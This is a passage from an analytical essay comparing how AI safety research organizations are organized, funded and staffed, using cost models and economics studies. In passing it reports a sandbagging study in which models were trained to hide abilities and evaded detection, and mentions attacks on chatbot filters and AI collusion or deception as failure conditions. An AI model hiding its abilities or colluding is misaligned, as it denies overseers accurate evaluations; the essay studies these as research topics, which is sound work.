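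The fund lets the institute back specialized ideas without employing the specialists. If an economics project fails, the grant ends and the institute doesn't have to find other work for an economist. The economist or the university bears most of the burden of switching to other work. In this role the institute is more like a philanthropic funder than like FAR.AI.

The institute also has less control over the projects it funds than an employer would. If one of the 60 projects made a breakthrough, the institute could offer it more money but couldn't assign the other 59 teams to help. The institute also needs enough expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones and to advise the people it funds. That expertise was concentrated in the alignment team, which lost researchers to Resolution the same year the first grants began.

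Two of the fund's backers, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop models that the institute tests. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the total. The fund supports outside researchers rather than the institute's testers, so the conflict of interest is less direct than if developers paid for the tests. The institute would still find it awkward to lose a major contributor after publishing a damaging result.

### What ministers can change

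The government can revise the institute's mandate at any time. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, they also gave it a stronger focus on national security. However, UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reports that the research agenda published that May put increasing emphasis on alignment and control.

Four months later, the Trump administration made a similar change in the United States, renaming the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to evaluate foreign AI systems and to help resist foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies. The center kept its remit to test for cyber and biological risks. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that work with an obvious link to national security is the least likely to be cut when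 political priorities change. Britain's institute also kept its alignment research, however, which lacked such a link.

New tasks may threaten slow research more than a new name does. On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami. He also offered its expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). All of this work needs people who understand advanced models, and managers with a standard due within weeks will be tempted to borrow them from research that has no deadline, such as work on a proof.

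No public breakdown exists of how the institute's researchers spend their time, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The government has given some urgent work to other bodies. The Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports, and £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The two bodies may spare the institute some emergencies, but they will probably compete with it for the same kinds of staff.

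Civil service pay makes hiring even harder because it generally can't match what AI developers offer. A September 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, *Misuse Red Team*, emphasizes the institute's resources and its direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. These appeal strongly to someone who wants to influence policy, but less to a theorist who wants five years of uninterrupted research. Pay may have had little to do with the departures to Resolution, which also promised its research directors considerable freedom.

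### Dependence on other countries' models

The institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements, and most leading developers are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

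Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only some American organizations could use it. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that anyone who relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

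Studying six areas of risk gave the institute little protection in this dispute, because tests of cyber, biological and persuasive abilities all need the same models. The institute could have continued its theoretical research, grants and tests of open models. But open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so ministers would have learned of new dangers late. The institute could also have waited to test closed models until they went on general sale, but developers may never release their most dangerous models for general sale.

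## Whether concentration brings depth and easier recruiting

People who favour single-agenda organizations expect that having everyone work on the same problem will produce deeper research and make good researchers easier to find. At ARC, almost everyone can follow a colleague's argument because they all work on the same conjecture. The UK AI Security Institute's virologists, by contrast, probably can't check a proof about debate and aren't expected to.

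Deep research here means research that solves problems that can't be solved without years of earlier work on the same subject. A single agenda might encourage this because researchers share concepts and so can build on each other's results. They can also reuse each other's tools, and their managers may understand the work well enough to judge it.

### Results that build on one another

Timaeus could not have developed patterning without its earlier work on susceptibilities, which patterning uses to choose training data. When Timaeus advertised for staff in April 2026, its theorists were extending SLT to reinforcement learning. If they succeed, their colleagues may be able to apply the measurements they already have to reinforcement learning, which the theory didn't previously cover.

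ARC's researchers share their concepts just as fully, but their results have built on one another much less. Explaining a 10-parameter network completely did not enable them to explain a 432-parameter one. A common vocabulary helps people see why a method failed, but the next problem may still be too different for earlier results to help. ARC's researchers also work together less than one might expect. In a 2025 advertisement, ARC said that most of its team worked on problems independently and that a typical researcher spent about a quarter of their time collaborating.

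Results can build on one another in a multi-agenda organization too. FAR.AI spent several years on one agenda while also pursuing others, and its attacks on chatbots' filters followed much the same approach as its earlier work on Go. Five people working on the same subject can presumably help each other as much inside an institute of a hundred as in their own organization, provided that managers don't keep reassigning them.

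### Tools that serve several projects

Timaeus also offers the best example of specialized tools with many uses. Its leaders supervise newcomers through MATS, a 10-week fellowship in AI safety research. According to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, a typical experimental project uses learning coefficients, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions. Fellows might use them to find circuits, erase particular knowledge from a model, or predict how much harmful code in the training data will make a model misbehave more generally.

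All these measurements depend on sampling. In April 2026 Timaeus wanted to hire a statistician to improve its sampling methods, which it called "the computational backbone of everything we do". One good hire could therefore speed up every project, and a flaw in the sampling could damage them all.

The UK institute gets much the same benefit without a single agenda. Its teams can use Inspect to test a model's knowledge of viruses, its hacking skill or its tendency to deceive, which are otherwise largely unrelated subjects. FAR.AI has been recruiting engineers to run its computing cluster and build software that all its research teams can use to retrain large open models. General engineering tools work across agendas, so concentration helps mainly with tools that are useful only within one theory, such as an estimator for the learning coefficient.

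### Managers who can judge the work

ARC's managers can assess its research themselves. Paul Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory, and Jacob Hilton was a set theorist before he worked on interpretability at OpenAI. The 2025 advertisement describes weekly meetings where the whole group discusses what to work on, and ARC wanted new staff to take part. In these meetings, colleagues would probably notice if a researcher had spent three months on a hopeless method.

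The UK institute's directors can't know every subject it covers, so they have to delegate. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) advertises posts on a team that studies whether people can still trust tests of AI models as the models become harder to understand. Joseph Bloom leads the team, and the institute named Geoffrey Irving as the team's adviser. The institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* (2026) advertises for someone who can tell when a model's answer about biology is scientifically meaningful and when it only sounds plausible. Delegation works as long as the directors choose the right experts and the experts stay, and Irving has since left for Resolution.

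MIRI's experience suggests that expertise may not help much with the biggest decisions. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky understood the 2017 research directions as well as anyone, yet Soares could not say why the project had failed. An expert manager can tell whether a proof is correct, but may be no better than an outsider at judging whether a series of correct proofs will ever make AI safer.

AI assistants may make expert managers more important. Timaeus says its assistants already write code, run experiments and do theoretical calculations, so the main bottleneck is checking their work. It compares this to supervising graduate students and prefers candidates who have supervised them. The UK institute also asks its researchers to supervise AI agents and verify what they produce. If AI makes research easy to carry out, any organization can start five agendas, but it will still need people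 who can spot subtle mistakes in each. This favours concentration for groups of ten, though an institute of a hundred can employ an expert for every agenda.

### Why paper counts are misleading

The number of papers an organization publishes is easy to find but is a poor measure of depth. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* advertisement listed more than 40 papers when the organization had more than 30 staff. A later *Research Scientist* advertisement gave the same figure when FAR.AI had more than 40 staff, as did *Research Engineer* when it had more than 50. FAR.AI had probably not updated the paper count, so the 40 per cent fall in papers per person that these figures imply is unlikely to be real.

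Joint work causes another problem for paper counts, because each organization gets credit for the whole paper and the count can't show whose expertise mattered. For example, the UK institute and FAR.AI's *Research* both list a 2025 study of sandbagging, in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to catch them. Tests of the models' answers and simple methods of reading their internals could not reliably distinguish a model hiding its ability from a weak one. Further training reliably brought the hidden abilities back, but it also improved some honest models, which could lead to false accusations.

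Theorists may also spend two years on a single proof, while a team that attacks chatbots can write a paper after every new release. Some of FAR.AI's and the UK institute's most useful tests are confidential, so they add nothing to the total. A better measure of depth would be whether a competent newcomer could have produced an organization's latest result without its earlier ones. Patterning would count as deep by this measure, but many attacks on chatbots might not, though they may do more good this year.

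### Evidence from other sciences

Three works from outside AI safety often come up in arguments about how to organize research, but none of them tested whether a single agenda produces better work than several.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) who had won prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison so that the groups had similar records. HHMI appoints investigators for five years at a time, tolerates early failures and lets them change projects. NIH mostly gives shorter grants for projects that scientists describe in advance.

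HHMI funding increased a scientist's output by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by an estimated 96 per cent. HHMI investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had written before their appointment. This is what we would expect if patient funding encourages people to take risks. But HHMI chose its investigators and may have seen promise that their publication records didn't show. It also gave them prestige and generous budgets, so the long horizon may not explain the whole effect.

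A biology laboratory is about the size of ARC or Timaeus, so the finding carries over reasonably well in scale. It supports giving researchers several years before judging them, which ARC's theorists need more than FAR.AI's testers do. But it doesn't support tying them to one idea, because HHMI backed people rather than projects, and an investigator whose idea failed could try another without losing funding. A donor who wanted to copy this in AI safety would give unrestricted long-term grants and let the researchers choose the agenda.

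In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing its references. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, its references or both. If 50 cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the references, the paper's disruption score is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3. Scores range from −1 to 1.

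Papers' average rank for disruption fell by about 70 percentile points as team size rose from one author to fifty. Large teams were more likely to develop recent, popular ideas. The pattern persisted in comparisons of small-team and large-team papers by the same person, so it doesn't just reflect differences between scientists who prefer to work alone and those who don't.

In the study, a team is the list of authors on one paper, so a large organization like the UK institute could assign three people to each project, and a ten-person organization could put all ten on every paper. The study gives managers some reason to keep project teams small, whatever the size of the organization. It also complicates the argument for depth, because if depth means building steadily on earlier results, it is closer to what large teams did well. ARC needs a disruptive idea, whereas Timaeus had a theory to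 apply to bigger models and may have needed more people.

Marblestone, Gamick, Kalil and colleagues (2022) made the most direct argument for concentration in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*. They proposed "focused research organizations", each with a full-time team, a budget of tens of millions of dollars and around five years to build one tool, dataset or technology. They argued that academic laboratories would be too small for such projects and would get little credit for the engineering, while companies couldn't make enough money from the results. The article measured no outcomes, and the first two such organizations had only started in 2021.

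Its reasoning applies best when people already know roughly what to build, such as a better sampler for Timaeus's measurements or a shared toolkit like Inspect. ARC doesn't know the route to its goal, so it couldn't write a convincing five-year schedule of milestones. It could still borrow the time limit, so that everyone decides in advance when to stop and look at the results.

### What employers ask for

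Recruitment notices show what these organizations want and how they try to attract it. The table combines notices from 2025 and 2026.

| Organization | Background | Typical trial or test | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Strong theory in mathematics, physics or computer science | About 10 weeks as a visitor | $150,000–400,000 |
| Timaeus | Machine-learning experiments, mathematics or statistical sampling | Paid work test | $80,000–200,000 |
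| Goodfire | PhD or equivalent in a quantitative science, experience with large models | Interviews, or a fellowship of 1–2 months | $200,000–400,000 plus equity |
| FAR.AI | PhD or several years' research in computing or statistics | Paid work trial of up to 2 weeks | $120,000–190,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Depends on the team | Interviews and technical tests | £65,000–145,000 |

The organizations with the narrowest agendas ask for surprisingly general skills. ARC wants theorists and treats experience with machine learning as a bonus. Timaeus doesn't require candidates to know SLT in any depth. Very few people do, so it has to hire mathematicians and physicists and teach them SLT.

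The UK's AI Security Institute, the organization with the widest range of agendas, also has the most specialized post, for a virologist. Candidates need a doctorate or equivalent experience in virology or a related field, enough knowledge of AI to argue with machine-learning researchers, and experience of assessing biological risks. They also need a level of security clearance that usually requires about ten years' residence in Britain. Very few people can meet all these conditions. The institute can cope with a vacancy like this because its cyber and alignment teams recruit from other professions. If ARC ran out of suitable mathematicians, it would have nobody else to hire for its main work.

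ARC and Timaeus also compete for the same people. Wilson Wu had worked on applications of SLT before he joined ARC, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. Both organizations have trained newcomers through MATS, whose theory track also looks for formal philosophers and economists. The person running an agent-foundations project in that track says that suitability is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill", so most formal philosophers and economists presumably wouldn't be suitable.

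Training can enlarge the pool of recruits without committing anyone to a single agenda. In April 2026 Iliad, an organization for applied mathematics in AI alignment, taught a four-week course with a different module on each of its 20 days. One day covered SLT, and others covered subjects such as mechanistic interpretability and data attribution. Iliad says it will select applicants for later courses on their estimated mathematical strength (*Announcing*, 2026). Students who liked the SLT day could apply to Timaeus, and the rest could draw on the other 19 days. Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, trained in a MATS group on deceptive AI before he took up SLT (MATS, *Jesse Hoogland*).

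Location affects recruiting at least as much as the agenda does. Goodfire wants staff in its San Francisco office five days a week, apart from one remote week a month, while FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries. FAR.AI can therefore hire some excellent interpretability researchers whom Goodfire can't.

### What clarity buys

Applicants to ARC can find out what they would work on, because MATS describes likely projects, such as estimating a network's average output or finding a counterexample to a proposed algorithm. FAR.AI presents variety as an attraction. Its earlier *Research Scientist* advertisement contrasts its portfolio with laboratories that bet on a single direction. The later *Research Scientist* omits the contrast and invites senior researchers to propose their own agendas. That suits someone who has an idea, but a recent graduate learns less from it about the work they would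 do in the next year.

The UK AI Security Institute mainly offers recruits influence over how governments and companies use AI. The endorsements on its *Careers* page come from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, both now listed as former staff.

A clear description of an organization's problem saves time by discouraging unsuitable applicants. Suppose 40 able mathematicians might be interested in an organization, but only 10 would be happy working on its problem for years. The organization can host 12 visitors and can't tell in advance which applicants are suitable. If all 40 apply, about 3 of the 12 visitors will be good matches. If a clear description puts off 24 of the 30 unsuitable people, only 16 apply and the organization can expect seven or eight good matches. ARC expected to invite a third to a half of its visitors to stay, or four to six out of 12, which suggests that its applicants had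 already sorted themselves to some extent.

A single agenda does not guarantee this clarity, however. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a physicist's account of a two-week visit to ARC. He understood ARC's early work on getting models to report what they know, but couldn't see what experiments would follow from it. The later goal of matching random sampling gave him something definite to work on, and during the visit he solved small problems suited to his training. He had known of ARC since it started, but he came because an ARC researcher he had met at a workshop invited him.

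A clear mission also doesn't seem to be enough for an organization to grow. ARC had four permanent staff in 2025, four years after its founding, while Timaeus grew from eight people in February 2025 to about 20 in April 2026. Both had one agenda and recruited from similar backgrounds, so the difference probably has more to do with money, hiring standards and how many newcomers each could supervise. Pay also makes comparisons with other organizations difficult. ARC and Goodfire both offer up to $400,000, more than twice FAR.AI's maximum, so any strong applicants they attract could be coming for the pay rather than for a single clear mission.

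### Losing the doubters

A clear description of an agenda puts off some able people who think the agenda is wrong and might have found its flaw. ARC has a use for such people because it regularly needs counterexamples to its own algorithms, and a mathematician could enjoy finding them while thinking the whole plan hopeless. Christiano, ARC's executive director, also doubts that the most ambitious version of the plan will succeed, giving it only about a 10 per cent chance.

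Goodfire asks applicants for more belief in its agenda. Its *Careers* page seeks people who think that understanding AI systems is essential to the future. *Research Scientist* asks for "deep commitment" to making interpretability accessible, but lists knowledge of interpretability only as a preference. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire says that everyone there is convinced that interpretability is "the most important technical problem of our generation". Some of them had left companies they founded or put academic careers on hold.

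Commitment like this helps people persist through the years of poor results that any hard problem will produce. It also gives them reasons to interpret those results favourably. Someone who gave up a career for an idea, owns shares in a company built on it and works beside people who did the same would find it painful to conclude that the idea was wrong. Goodfire's researchers have criticized their own methods, including sparse autoencoders, but each time they concluded that they should do interpretability differently. That may well have been correct, but it is also the conclusion that staff selected for their belief in interpretability would be likely to reach.

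Departures can make an organization more uniform even if it hires sceptics. When David Matolcsi left ARC, which had only four permanent staff that year, it lost a good deal of its internal criticism. ARC's shared building makes up for some of that loss. It houses 15 to 20 safety organizations, including Redwood Research, so ARC researchers can have lunch with people who have no stake in whether explanations exist.

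People with strong convictions can still change course, as Yudkowsky and Soares did when they gave up MIRI's 2017 research directions. Nobody seems to have measured whether single-agenda groups are slower than other groups to recognize failure.

The UK's AI Security Institute tries to hire people with the opposite temperament. Its careers page says it wants pragmatists who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't". This attitude should make failed projects easier to end, but it could also end a good one, such as a long proof that may not affect any decisions for five years. The institute also wants researchers who can find flaws in safety claims. Many of those claims come from AI developers, and it is easier to be sceptical about another organization's work than about one's own.

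FAR.AI's breadth may not protect it from attachment to an agenda either. A senior researcher who joins to pursue her own agenda has at least as much reason to defend it as a theorist at ARC, and she may lead the small group that works on it. FAR.AI's managers can compare her results with those of other agendas, while ARC's managers can't. But she will probably know more about her subject than her managers do, and they will have to decide how much to trust her optimism.

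## When a bet fails, who can move the people and the money

When an agenda fails, some of its organization's people and money may still be useful. A director can give the researchers other work, a donor can award the next grant to someone else, and the researchers can look for new jobs. Only the first requires a multi-agenda organization. The case for managing several agendas together therefore depends on whether directors reallocate people and money better than donors and job-seekers do, and on how much reallocation helps at all.

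### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented, and their only purpose is to show which assumptions make the most difference.

Suppose that 20 researchers on one agenda have a 10 per cent chance of success. Their director could instead split them into four teams of five, each with its own agenda, and the four agendas would succeed or fail independently. Whether the split raises the chance of at least one success depends on how quickly an agenda's chance falls as it loses staff.

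| If an agenda's chance is proportional to | Chance for each team of five | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 10% ÷ 4 = 2.5% | 1 − 0.975⁴ = 9.6% |
| The square of its staff | 10% ÷ 16 = 0.625% | 1 − 0.99375⁴ = 2.5% |
| The square root of its staff | 10% ÷ 2 = 5% | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% |

(In the last column, the fourth power is the chance that all four teams fail.)

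In the first row, splitting the researchers lowers their chance of success only slightly, from 10 to 9.6 per cent, because more than one team occasionally succeeds and that counts as a single success. If researchers make each other much more productive, as in the second row, splitting them cuts the chance by three-quarters. If the first few people on a subject do most of the useful thinking, as in the third, splitting them nearly doubles it. Nobody knows which row best fits AI safety research, and the answer may well differ between agendas.

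In a larger example, four agendas have 20 people each. Each agenda has a 20 per cent chance of being viable, meaning that its bet is true, and a viable agenda has a 50 per cent chance of success. Each agenda therefore has a 10 per cent chance of success (0.2 × 0.5), and the chance that at least one succeeds is 34.4 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). Housing the agendas in one organization of 80 people instead of four of 20 doesn't change these chances unless somebody moves resources between agendas.

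Now suppose that an early review reveals which agendas are viable. Staff from the others join the viable ones and raise their chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. Each agenda then has a 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent, chance of being viable and succeeding, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.86⁴, or 45.3 per cent. (If all four are viable, there is nobody to move, but this happens only once in 625 cases and doesn't change the rounded figure.)

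Reallocation adds about 11 percentage points here. It cannot raise the total above 59 per cent, because 41 per cent of the time none of the four agendas is viable.

The review also has to be fairly accurate. If it wrongly rejected two in every seven viable agendas and the director closed them, each agenda's chance would fall back to 10 per cent, the same as if the organization had left everyone where they were. Mistakes on that scale seem quite possible in reviews of theoretical research like ARC's.

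Finally, if all four agendas share an assumption, either all are viable or none is. There is a 20 per cent chance that all are viable, and if they are, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75 per cent. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.9375, or 18.75 per cent. Reallocation can't improve on this, because if one agenda isn't viable, the others aren't either. The shared assumption lowers the chance of success by about 16 percentage points, more than the review and reallocation added, so with these numbers it matters more to choose bets that don't fail together than to choose who manages them.

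### Bets that fail together

It is difficult to tell in advance which bets are correlated. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) made a first attempt to do so for seven techniques that aim to make AI systems safe through training or design. They start from defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they all fail under the same conditions, they will fail together 10 per cent of the time, and the last nine will add nothing. The same reasoning applies to research agendas when one success would be enough.

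Dung and Mai listed seven conditions that might defeat an AI safety technique, such as AI systems colluding, models learning to deceive early in training, and abilities advancing in sudden jumps. They then judged which techniques each condition would threaten. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, respectively from people, another AI system, and a supervisor weaker than the model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. If an institute had a team for each, the three agendas would amount to one bet in most of the situations Dung and Mai worry about, because any of those five conditions could defeat them all.

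Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Debate might expose a deceptive model that had learned to fool representation engineering. Representation engineering doesn't rely on a human judge or on two AI systems not colluding, as debate does. According to Dung and Mai, both would still fail if a model learned to behave well in training but generalized dangerously from it. So would every other technique on their list except Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains the world without acting in it. The UK AI Security Institute supports work on Scientist AI through its grant to LawZero. However, Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have little reason to use it.

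The UK institute already works on debate and Goodfire on models' internal activity, so the field doesn't need one organization to do both for the sake of diversification. A better argument for a multi-agenda organization is that testing whether the techniques work in combination, which Dung and Mai consider an open question, requires both kinds of expertise in the same project.

Dung and Mai made these judgements themselves and call their analysis exploratory. They also left out control and model testing, which are most of what Redwood and the UK institute are known for. The possibility they describe is close to Christiano's fear that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Bets can also share a deadline, as MIRI's two agendas did, and comparing techniques would not have revealed that correlation.

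### Picking winners or keeping the peace

Economists have studied directors' decisions mostly in conglomerates, companies with several unrelated businesses. Stein (1997) argued in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* that a conglomerate's headquarters, unlike a bank that lends to businesses, controls them all and can take money from one to give to another. Stein wrote that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition" (quoted in Brusco and Panunzi, 2005). Even a chief executive who mainly wants to run a large company would presumably prefer a more valuable one of the same size, so she has some reason to choose well.

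The director of a multi-agenda institute is in much the same position as this chief executive, while a donor is more like the bank. But Stein also concluded that the arrangement may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to diversify, because the agendas a director can compare most reliably are probably the most similar, and similar agendas are also the most likely to fail together.

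Three years later Stein helped to make the opposite case. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, tried to explain a common observation, that strong divisions of a conglomerate often end up subsidizing weak ones. In their model, the head of each division divides her time between useful work and making herself attractive to other employers, which strengthens her position when she next negotiates with the chief executive. The time she spends on self-promotion, r, costs her

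γθ[f(h) − f(h − r)]

Here h is her total time, f converts working time into output, θ is her division's productivity, and γ is her personal stake in its output. If her division is half as productive as another, she loses half as much by spending time on self-promotion instead of work, so she does more of it.

The head of a strong division will often stay without persuasion, because running a large and successful operation is worth more to her than an outside offer, but the head of a weak one needs a reason to stay. Shareholders would rather the chief executive offered her a cash bonus. Under the contract in the model, however, the chief executive is personally better off giving her a bigger budget than her division deserves, so the weak division grows at the strong one's expense.

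Nobody seems to have tested this in a research institute, but parts of it seem to apply. A director who can't match the salaries at AI companies might try to keep a well-known researcher by giving her two more staff and extra computing power, even though her agenda is going badly. Scharfstein and Stein expect the most waste when divisions differ a lot in strength and the chief executive's own rewards depend little on the result. Directors of nonprofits and government bodies usually earn about the same whichever agenda they favour. Reallocation is also more valuable when agendas differ a lot in strength, so directors would be most tempted to give in when moving resources would help most.

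An important difference is that a company's weak division is assumed to have low productivity, whereas a research agenda that looks weak may be a good idea that hasn't had time to work. If directors can't tell a bad agenda from one that needs more time, protecting apparently weak agendas for a while could be sensible. Directors don't always avoid conflict, either. MIRI's leaders closed an agenda they had lost faith in.

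Research on companies hasn't settled which effect is larger. Investors have tended to value conglomerates below comparable collections of specialized firms, which fits the second account better than the first, though some economists dispute the evidence. Those studies also measure profits, and an institute might reasonably accept a lower average return to improve the chance that at least one agenda succeeds.

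### Companies with one drug

Drug development is a closer comparison for single-agenda organizations. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 potential cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Some belonged to established companies with several products in development. Others belonged to young companies that had never brought a drug to market and often had only one worth pursuing.

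The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I, which mainly checks its safety, to Phase II, which looks for signs that it works. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to go on to Phase III or win approval. We would expect this if managers kept developing weak drugs because they had no others. The pattern was stronger in young companies with large cash reserves.

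Young companies have less experience than established ones as well as fewer products, so some of them may have been worse at judging early results. But the finding about cash supports Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation, since money by itself shouldn't make managers worse judges. The finding also complicates the usual advice to give theorists long, generous grants, because such grants protect researchers from having to abandon a difficult idea too early but also make it easier to continue with one that has failed.

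A single-agenda AI safety group might be even slower to stop than a young drug company, because it has no equivalent of a Phase II trial. ARC's task of matching sampling on a 432-parameter network is unusually close to one, though. The staff of a single-agenda group also have general skills, so a mathematician whose conjecture fails can work on something else, whereas a failed molecule is almost worthless.

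### What it costs to change subject

After a director changes the agenda, the researchers still have to learn the new subject. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their previous work across millions of papers and patents. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had on average. This penalty had grown over about five decades, and it also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19, even though they had an obvious reason to change subject. Moving can still be the right choice for researchers whose agenda can no longer succeed, because they have little to lose. They should compare the new work's expected impact, after the penalty, with what more years on the old work would produce.

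In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, economist Kyle Myers (2019) estimated what it takes to persuade scientists to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

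Myers also looked at who applied. A scientist would have to expect about $4 million, far more than the agency's usual grants provide, to change direction by 30 per cent on his measure of how much a new project differs from earlier work. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a different, qualitatively small change at about $1 million a year, four times the normal funding.

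Money also mattered less than familiarity with the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists whose work was in the top percentile for similarity to the topic were far more likely to apply, an effect roughly 100 times larger than at the 80th percentile.

These sums shouldn't be applied directly to AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may have to retrain a laboratory and replace its equipment, whereas a theorist at ARC mainly has to retrain herself. Myers also measured how much scientists would want before they moved, not how much output they would lose. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), the final version, adds that the extra cost of directing research towards a topic may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants.

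The preference for familiar work probably does carry over, so researchers who choose their own next jobs will tend to pick work that needs the least retraining. That work can also be the most correlated with the bet they just lost. A specialist in singular learning theory who lost her job might apply to ARC before a team that attacks chatbots, because she could still use most of her training there. But if her old agenda failed because theory was too slow, ARC's may fail for the same reason.

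Myers was surprised that almost no scientific funder paid people simply to change direction. AI safety has grants of this kind, but they are for people entering the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that became a significant grantmaker in 2026, gives up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and decides in 12 days on average. Someone who already works in AI safety and needs six months to learn a different part of it doesn't fit that description, although helping them may cost less.

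### Donors as portfolio managers

Diversification can also be a donor's job. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that different teams should start from different assumptions because nobody knew what future AI systems would look like. Some teams assumed that future systems would resemble current ones and ran experiments, while others worked from first principles without that assumption. Researchers also disagreed about whether to define a goal explicitly or let a system learn it from data, and whether to build one unified system or many limited parts that check each other. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it covered a reasonable combination of assumptions that nobody else was exploring.

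Krakovna gave MIRI as an example. Its work was controversial, but she considered it quite useful to the field because its combination of assumptions was unique. MIRI later gave up that work, which doesn't prove her wrong, since some bets in any sensible portfolio will fail. But the value of covering an assumption depends on the field learning what happened, and MIRI kept most of the results of its 2017 directions private. Under her rule, donors also still have to decide which assumptions are reasonable and how much money each deserves, which is the hard part. She suggested that grantmakers filter proposals for quality and then perhaps hold a lottery, which would at least limit the effect of their own theories.

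Drug research gives donors a reason to fund the more unusual bets. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to later ones with similar molecules. Novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs, but incremental ones were easier to evaluate. An organization that compares its agendas after a year will therefore tend to keep the incremental ones. It also gets only part of the benefit from a novel agenda, because other groups can use what it learns. A donor who cares about the whole field also values the benefit to those other groups.

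Donors know less than directors about any particular project. A director can ask a researcher directly why an experiment has stalled, while a donor usually relies on reports, interviews and advisers. But a donor can see many organizations at once, including rivals working on the same problem, which makes it easier to notice that one group is a year behind or that four grantees depend on the same assumption.

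How quickly money can move after a project fails depends more on when the grant ends than on how quickly the donor decides. If a two-year project fails after three months, and its terms don't let the donor stop payments, the donor may have to wait 21 months to put the money elsewhere. A director could have moved the staff in a few weeks. Applying for a new grant can also be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round to applicants on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its open calls for capacity-building, although it finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications.

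The researcher has the least time to wait. If she has no savings, or her visa depends on her job, even a month's delay can force her out of the field.

Donors also have fewer reasons than a director to protect an old agenda, since their jobs rarely depend on it. But they have reputations to protect, and friends among the people they support. Their financial interests are easier to limit. For example, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't profit from policies it supports.

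Rapid growth in donors' budgets makes it hard to judge how well they reallocate money. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. A donor whose budget doubles in a year can fund new agendas without cutting old ones, as FAR.AI's managers could.

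### How many independent judgements

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles 13 funders and roughly estimates their giving. The seven that expected to give the most in 2026 are below.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
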